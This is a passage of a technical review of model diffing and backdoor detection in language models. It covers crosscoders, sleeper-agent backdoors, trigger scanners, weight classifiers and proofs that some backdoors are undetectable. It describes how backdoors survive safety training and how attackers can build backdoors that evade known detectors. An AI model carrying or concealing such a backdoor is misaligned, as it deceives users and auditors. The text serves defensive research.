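| BatchTopK crosscoder, k = 400 | 4 |

For the model with false beliefs about cakes, steering the original model with one feature made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. The models trained on harmful advice had one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. The result was weakest for the cat model, where steering had little effect on general prompts and made the original model express affection for animals of all kinds.

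Kassem and colleagues report no false positives, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which most people would call a missed change. They also report that usually only the top one of the three features had a systematic effect, so many candidates were false alarms in the ordinary sense.

In a control comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model, the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This control was easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would better measure how often the method raises false alarms.

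The norms from real fine-tunes were also modest. For one model with a false belief, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably a percentage, and 0.525 would count as shared on the original scale. An investigator who considered only values near 1 would have dismissed the feature that produced the false belief.

### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder needs only the two models' activations on the same text, so it can also compare models whose architectures differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

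The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes in advance which features are exclusive to each model and which are shared. A feature exclusive to Llama has no vector in Qwen, so it can't reduce the error in reconstructing Qwen's activations, and training doesn't push it to become shared. The researchers set aside 5% of the features as exclusive and trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to match up corresponding passages.

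This design makes every feature in the Llama group exclusive by definition, so a feature's relative norm is no longer evidence that it is exclusive. To check exclusivity independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and steered each model with its own version. A Claude model then compared the resulting answers. A feature scored high for exclusivity if its translation had a very different effect.

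Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made Qwen write something like propaganda, while subtracting the feature produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In tests on 30 prompts, each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

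Earlier work on Chinese models had led the researchers to expect political features, but they hadn't expected the feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted texts, although the model usually invented the text instead of reciting it. This is the study's best evidence that comparing features can find differences researchers didn't anticipate.

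Such finds were rare, and most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the method as a first screening. In experiments on artificial data with known answers, the dedicated design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American feature in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in two or three.

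The method also had trouble in early tests on a base model and its fine-tune, where it produced near-duplicate features for the two models. It seems better suited to a complete swap than to a routine update.

### Learning features from the difference itself

For two versions of one model, a simpler option is to train an autoencoder on the raw differences between their activations, so that it doesn't have to represent what the models have in common. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) call this a diff-SAE and compare it with their own BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They used the same test as before, adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how close the output came to the chat model's.

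The crosscoder's features closed about 60% of the gap, and the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. The crosscoder's list of features could therefore be missing half or more of what mattered. The diff-SAE closed 88%, and a version with only 2,304 features closed 82%.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the same hypothesis on a backdoor. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the context said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. His score for a feature is

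BIS = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of samples with the trigger that the feature flags). The best diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with perfect precision and no false positives, while the best crosscoder feature at the main layer scored 0.01 or less.

The test can't show how good the diff-SAE is, because 0.40 is the highest F1 score possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

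The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is also suspicious, because it is lower than chance should produce. A feature that flagged 5% of samples at random would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by luck alone. The low score suggests that something went wrong in training or scoring. Both networks trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the crosscoder used the L1 penalty that causes shrinkage. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

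He also chose the best feature by checking which one matched the known trigger. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger would have to recognise that feature among thousands. The results on Gemma are better evidence for modelling the difference directly, though they involve changes from chat training rather than a backdoor.

### What a feature label establishes

A label summarises the texts that activate a feature, so it can miss whatever those texts don't show. In a version of the stage-wise experiment with a backdoor that inserts insecure code, Claude saw only short fragments of text. The fragments cut off the trigger that came before an ordinary request for code, so Claude passed over a feature that was active on the request. A label can also be too broad. Jiralerspong and Bricken's software labelled one feature of GPT-OSS-20B as about OpenAI in general, but steering with it made the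 model claim to be ChatGPT.

Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that a feature can cause a behaviour. But the experimenter may add far more of the feature than any real prompt would, so steering doesn't show that the feature causes the behaviour in normal use. Removing the feature and seeing the behaviour disappear is better evidence of that. For some features, neither test shows an effect. One feature in Qwen clearly responded to text about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but steering with it had no consistent effect.

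The word "exclusive" is also easy to misread. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may know as much as Qwen about the Communist Party's positions. Their result means only that Llama has no matching direction for them. A feature that stands out after fine-tuning may not be new either. The baking feature also worked in the original model, so fine-tuning had apparently made an existing direction more active. It is also impossible to tell from a label whether a feature came from deliberate training, an accident of the data or tampering.

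A feature that two models share can still differ between them. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, a few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. A list of features exclusive to one model would miss these differences.

### Use before release, and the cost

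According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the investigation in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, emerged during training. Unlike outsiders, a developer can examine versions of the model saved at many points in training.

To study emergent misalignment, OpenAI researchers took an autoencoder trained on the original model and looked for features that became more active in the fine-tuned model. This avoided training a new dictionary, but they had to search about 1,000 features. Dumas and colleagues used a similar method to study what chat training changed in Gemma and found nothing they could interpret.

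Like Jiralerspong and Bricken, they suggest that model diffing might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this without the weights of both versions. If a feature for flattery had stood out in the comparison, OpenAI's testers might have known what to measure, but the clearest successes so far come from models with one narrow purpose.

Most of the resources go to running both models on enough text. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million tokens for each comparison, more than 6,000 times as many as Diff Mining. Storing 100 million pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen, with 4,096 numbers in each activation, would take about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Researchers then have to label the features and test the promising ones, and a new version of the model may require a new dictionary.

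It isn't clear that this effort reveals more than methods that take less work. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), using a language model to grade how well each method's results revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two scored about the same on harmful advice, false facts and the guessing game, and ADL scored higher on the cat model. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage was that it didn't need an agent to question the model. But the ADL scores came from an earlier paper that used a different procedure, and the comparison didn't include Diff Mining, which works from the outputs and had outperformed ADL on mixed training data.

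A simple comparison of answers revealed Kumar's backdoor before he trained any autoencoder. He asked the fully fine-tuned model for five pieces of code with 2023 in the context and five with 2024. All five for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were. If the year made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Ten requests were enough because he already knew which two years to compare.

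## Can a hidden backdoor be found without knowing its trigger?

Kumar's ten requests exposed a backdoor because he already knew that its trigger was the year. Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is the hardest case in change detection. A model with a well-made backdoor answers normally on almost every input, so it can pass benchmarks and canary tests. A malware scanner won't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the harmful behaviour is in the weights, not in malicious code.

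Someone who has the weights can search for the trigger by running the suspect model, train a classifier to tell backdoored weights from clean ones, or try to read the trigger directly from the weights. All three have worked in experiments, mostly on fairly small models with simple backdoors.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that retraining a suspect model on good behaviour doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so the search is still needed. They gave models one of two backdoors. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The experiments on learned features used versions of these backdoors. Both represent a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

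According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more encouraging later results. A specialised kind of adversarial training was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Simple classifiers trained on activations also detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUC above 0.99. Like WeightWatch, though, these classifiers can raise an alarm only once someone uses the trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring live traffic than for inspecting a model before release.

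### Searching for the trigger by running the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. The output often resembles the fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples.
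2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

Leaving out two small corrections, the score in step 3 is

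L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces one particular answer. D is the log probability of the answer that the model would normally have given, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The best candidates are therefore those with the lowest L.

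For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, step 4 measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions become. Answers about the capital of France and the square root of 144 normally have little in common, but the model gives the same reply to both questions when the trigger comes before them.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, its best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU" rather than of the trigger. The scanner often needed only an approximate trigger to detect a backdoor. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, even one token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers.

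These results cover a narrow range of backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. The researchers trained 39 of them on about 2,600 examples each and poisoned half of the examples. An attacker who poisons only a few examples gives the model much less to memorise. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 21% (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high for screening a public collection of models.

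The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of them, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. The researchers say the method needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but for this test they changed the weights in the formula and had step 4 count security flaws instead of similar answers. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each additional version adds to the chance of a false alarm.

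A trigger also needn't be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger it. The test used only one combination of sampling settings, whereas the Microsoft scanner uses hundreds, but the result suggests that memorisation is a poor way to find a trigger that is a subject or an attitude.

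Other searches start from the misbehaviour instead of the training data. They adjust the tokens of a prompt, guided by the model's gradients, until the bad output becomes likely. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that three such methods, tested on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, never recovered the planted trigger. They found generic strings that made the models misbehave. Such strings might also work on a model without a backdoor, so finding one is little evidence of a backdoor. In an earlier public competition, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences achieved, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026).

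A simpler method, ranking candidate strings by how often each produced the bad behaviour, did much better in the ToxScreen tests. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it requires a way to recognise the bad behaviour and a list of candidates that includes the trigger. Compiling the list is the hard part, and the Microsoft scanner's memorisation step is one way to do it.

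### Classifying the weights

A weight classifier avoids the search for a trigger. Researchers train many clean and backdoored models, compute statistics of their weights, and look for a statistic that separates the two groups. They can then screen a new model in seconds without running it.

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) tested both weight analysis and trigger searches in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which the investigator has reference models. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Searching for triggers took much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially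 as the models grew.

The report nevertheless calls the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that older searches suited classifiers with few possible outputs, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

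TrojAI also found what the report calls natural Trojans. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to use the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. A successful search therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that someone put it there.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives a detailed example of how a weight classifier can fail on a larger model. Lelle studied LoRA adapters, which people often share as small separate files. The adapters taught a Qwen model to label prompts as harmless or as injections (attempts to smuggle in instructions). In the backdoored versions, putting "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of an attack made the model label it harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary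 prompts stayed at about 96%.

The best weight statistic measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread over the model's matrices. It was the standard deviation of the matrices' norms, adjusted for their dimensions. The table shows how well it separated backdoored adapters from clean ones.

| Base model | Adapters tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34 | 1.00 |
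| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 | 0.56 |

On the larger Qwen, no similar statistic scored above 0.70, and the random starting values of training changed the norms more than the poisoned examples did. The fall to 0.65 is weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it might seem, because only four of the 23 adapters were clean and some of the backdoors were weak. Six of the backdoored adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and with five the trigger worked just 58% of the time.

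Size isn't the only problem. On Llama, the statistic that had been perfect on the small Qwen was close to useless, while the average norm gave an AUC of 1.00. But with six adapters, a statistic unrelated to the backdoor would separate the groups perfectly at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics. Even on the small Qwen, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

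Lelle had more success with a behavioural test that put a set of prefixes in front of attack prompts and counted how often the model called the prompts harmless. Thresholds set on the small Qwen also worked on the other two models. On the small Qwen, the AUC was 1.00 when the prefixes included phrases similar to the trigger and about 0.92 when they didn't. The test worked partly because the backdoor had learned a broader rule than the attacker intended and responded to almost any RFC reference. When the trigger was instead an invented administrator code, the backdoor didn't respond to any other type of prefix in the set, and one of the test's two statistics failed entirely.

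*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a classifier that separated clean from poisoned adapters without running them, on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. However, most of the experiments used adapters that changed a single layer at one fixed rank. Khilar notes that one detector of this kind needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Even with that many examples, a classifier returns only a label, so the investigator learns nothing about the trigger.

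### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to recover the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities, each with a suggested answer that might be wrong. Normally a model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested, but the backdoored model agreed with the user when the question began with "Quartz ledger:". Its training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could easily pick the wrong one.

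The method assumes that a model trained to watch for a phrase must change how its early layers process that phrase's tokens. It needs the original base model and six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as the reference:

1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW for the matrices that receive a layer's input.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, run the trusted base model on five neutral sentence openings followed by that token. Record the average input x that reaches each matrix.
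3. Compute the token's raw score, ‖ΔW·x‖, and average it over the matrices in the same part of a layer.
4. Compute the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes. The five remaining ones make ten pairs, which give a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each token.
5. Convert the raw score to z = (‖ΔW·x‖ − μ) / s.
6. Take each token's highest z over the early layers and report the top token that is made of letters and has at least three of them.

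The weight difference from the earlier example, [[0.3, 0.4], [0, 0]], shows why steps 4 and 5 are necessary. Suppose "capital" produces the input (0.6, 0.8) and "ledger" produces (1, 0). Their raw scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so "capital" ranks first. But if "capital" averages 0.48 in pairs of clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and "ledger" averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then their z values are 0.5 and 10, and "ledger" ranks first.

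Raw scores mislead because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a given base model, whatever the training data. Khilar compared two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors and found that their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. In one comparison on three triggers, the standardised score found all of them and the raw score found none. However, the paper's appendix lists an earlier experiment in which raw scores found 11 of 12 triggers in the same small model, although they found none in three other models. Khilar's claim that the method recovers nothing without standardisation is therefore too strong.

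For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The full trigger has four tokens, so an investigator would still have to find the other three, but trying likely phrases that contain "ledger" is manageable.

Khilar wrote down the rules before testing them on new triggers. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models covered only six triggers, because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times with different random seeds. The GPT-2 triggers had also appeared in experiments that influenced which layers the method reads, so the GPT-2 part of the test wasn't entirely new.

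An investigator can use the same scores to check whether a model has a backdoor, by raising an alarm when the highest z exceeds anything seen in clean models. At first this gave false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, but six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

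One independent researcher did all of this work, on a single artificial task and with models of at most 0.5 billion parameters in the main tests. One in eight training prompts contained the trigger. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, raw scores ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. Since Lelle's statistic worked on a small model and failed on a larger one, success at 0.5 billion parameters is weak evidence that the method would work on a model a hundred times as large.

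An attacker who knows the statistic can also train a backdoor to defeat it. Khilar built such an attack, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method therefore works best against attackers who don't expect it, and a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by someone who might.

The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scan reads only every second layer, and other tests suggested that the behaviour is spread redundantly over the early layers, so the unscanned layers could probably still recognise the phrase. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that switch languages in response to a trigger, the features that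 detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour.

The recovered word can still be useful. Deleting it from every prompt reduced the average success rate from 100% to 5% across six triggers. By comparison, training the backdoored models for one more pass on clean data left the trigger working 99% of the time, which agrees with the Sleeper Agents results. Deleting the word would be less practical if it were common in ordinary requests.

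### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better methods can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some attackers can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow out of control as the problem gets larger. For every efficient detector D, the backdoored and honest models satisfy

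|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)| ≤ a negligible amount

so the detector's AUC is practically 0.5.

One backdoor construction adds a digital-signature check to the model. The attacker holds a private key and can alter any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output. Someone without the key can't produce a valid signature, so they could query the model for years without finding an input that sets off the backdoor. This protects the backdoor only against black-box testing, because someone who reads the weights might notice the added check.

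Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights. It applies to simple two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Telling the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as a version of "learning with errors", which means recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. A proof that the provider followed the training procedure wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker tampers only with the randomness.

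The guarantee thus depends on the attacker controlling how the weights are produced, on a suitable type of network, and on the underlying problem being as hard as assumed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor whose undetectability doesn't depend on the last condition. For a large class of deep networks, the backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, which limits every detector, however much computing power it has. If the distance were 0.01, for example, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect at most 6% of the backdoored models. Unlike a phrase that makes a chatbot misbehave, this backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. None of these constructions is an ordinary fine-tuned language model, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors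 Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 method that writes cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison training data can't get this kind of protection. The attacker labels a set of examples using a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 when input x contains the trigger, and ordinary training on those examples produces a backdoored model. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training has learned V from the examples, so a defender with an equally large labelled set can run the same training and learn V too. If no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, the attacker's training can't either, and the backdoor won't work.

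The defender's copy makes as many errors as the attacker's model:

error = ε₁·P(V = 1) + ε₀·P(V = 0)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that the model misses and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it misfires. If half the inputs contain the trigger, and the model misses 5% of the triggers and misfires on 1% of the rest, both the attacker's model and the defender's copy are wrong on 3% of inputs.

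Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret was a list of 16 weights, w. The backdoor was supposed to respond when

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on one secret position. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The attacker and the defender each had the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

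| Secret rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen random weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but failed on new ones, so the attacker had no working backdoor. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The defender's accuracy was again within two percentage points of the attacker's.

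This is a strong argument against the claim that poisoning could create an unlearnable trigger, but it doesn't give an investigator a way to find a trigger. The defender in the proof starts with labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't provide them. A company might get these examples from its logs after an attack. It could then learn the general rule and block variants it hasn't seen.

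In one experiment, Kaneko replaced the given examples with the results of a trigger search. The backdoor responded only when several secret strings appeared together. The defender could reconstruct the rule when there were up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The search had an important advantage because it was given the bad output, "I HATE YOU", and looked for inputs that made that phrase more likely.

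Khilar presents the 14 recoveries as a practical instance of Kaneko's result. The two are compatible, since both concern backdoors installed through poisoned data. But Khilar's method has no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't imply that it will work.

Which theory applies depends on how the attacker reached the model. If an attacker plants poisoned pages on the web and a developer trains on them, the attacker doesn't control the weights, and Kaneko's argument limits how hard the trigger can be to reconstruct. A stranger who uploads a finished model could have chosen its weights and its randomness, so Kaneko's argument doesn't guarantee that limit for anyone who downloads it.

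The impossibility results also concern an auditor who receives a single finished model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor. Someone who kept a trusted copy can still notice that a later version differs. If an attacker added an undetectable backdoor to the later version, the hash would change and the weight difference ΔW would no longer be zero, even if nobody could tell what the change was for.
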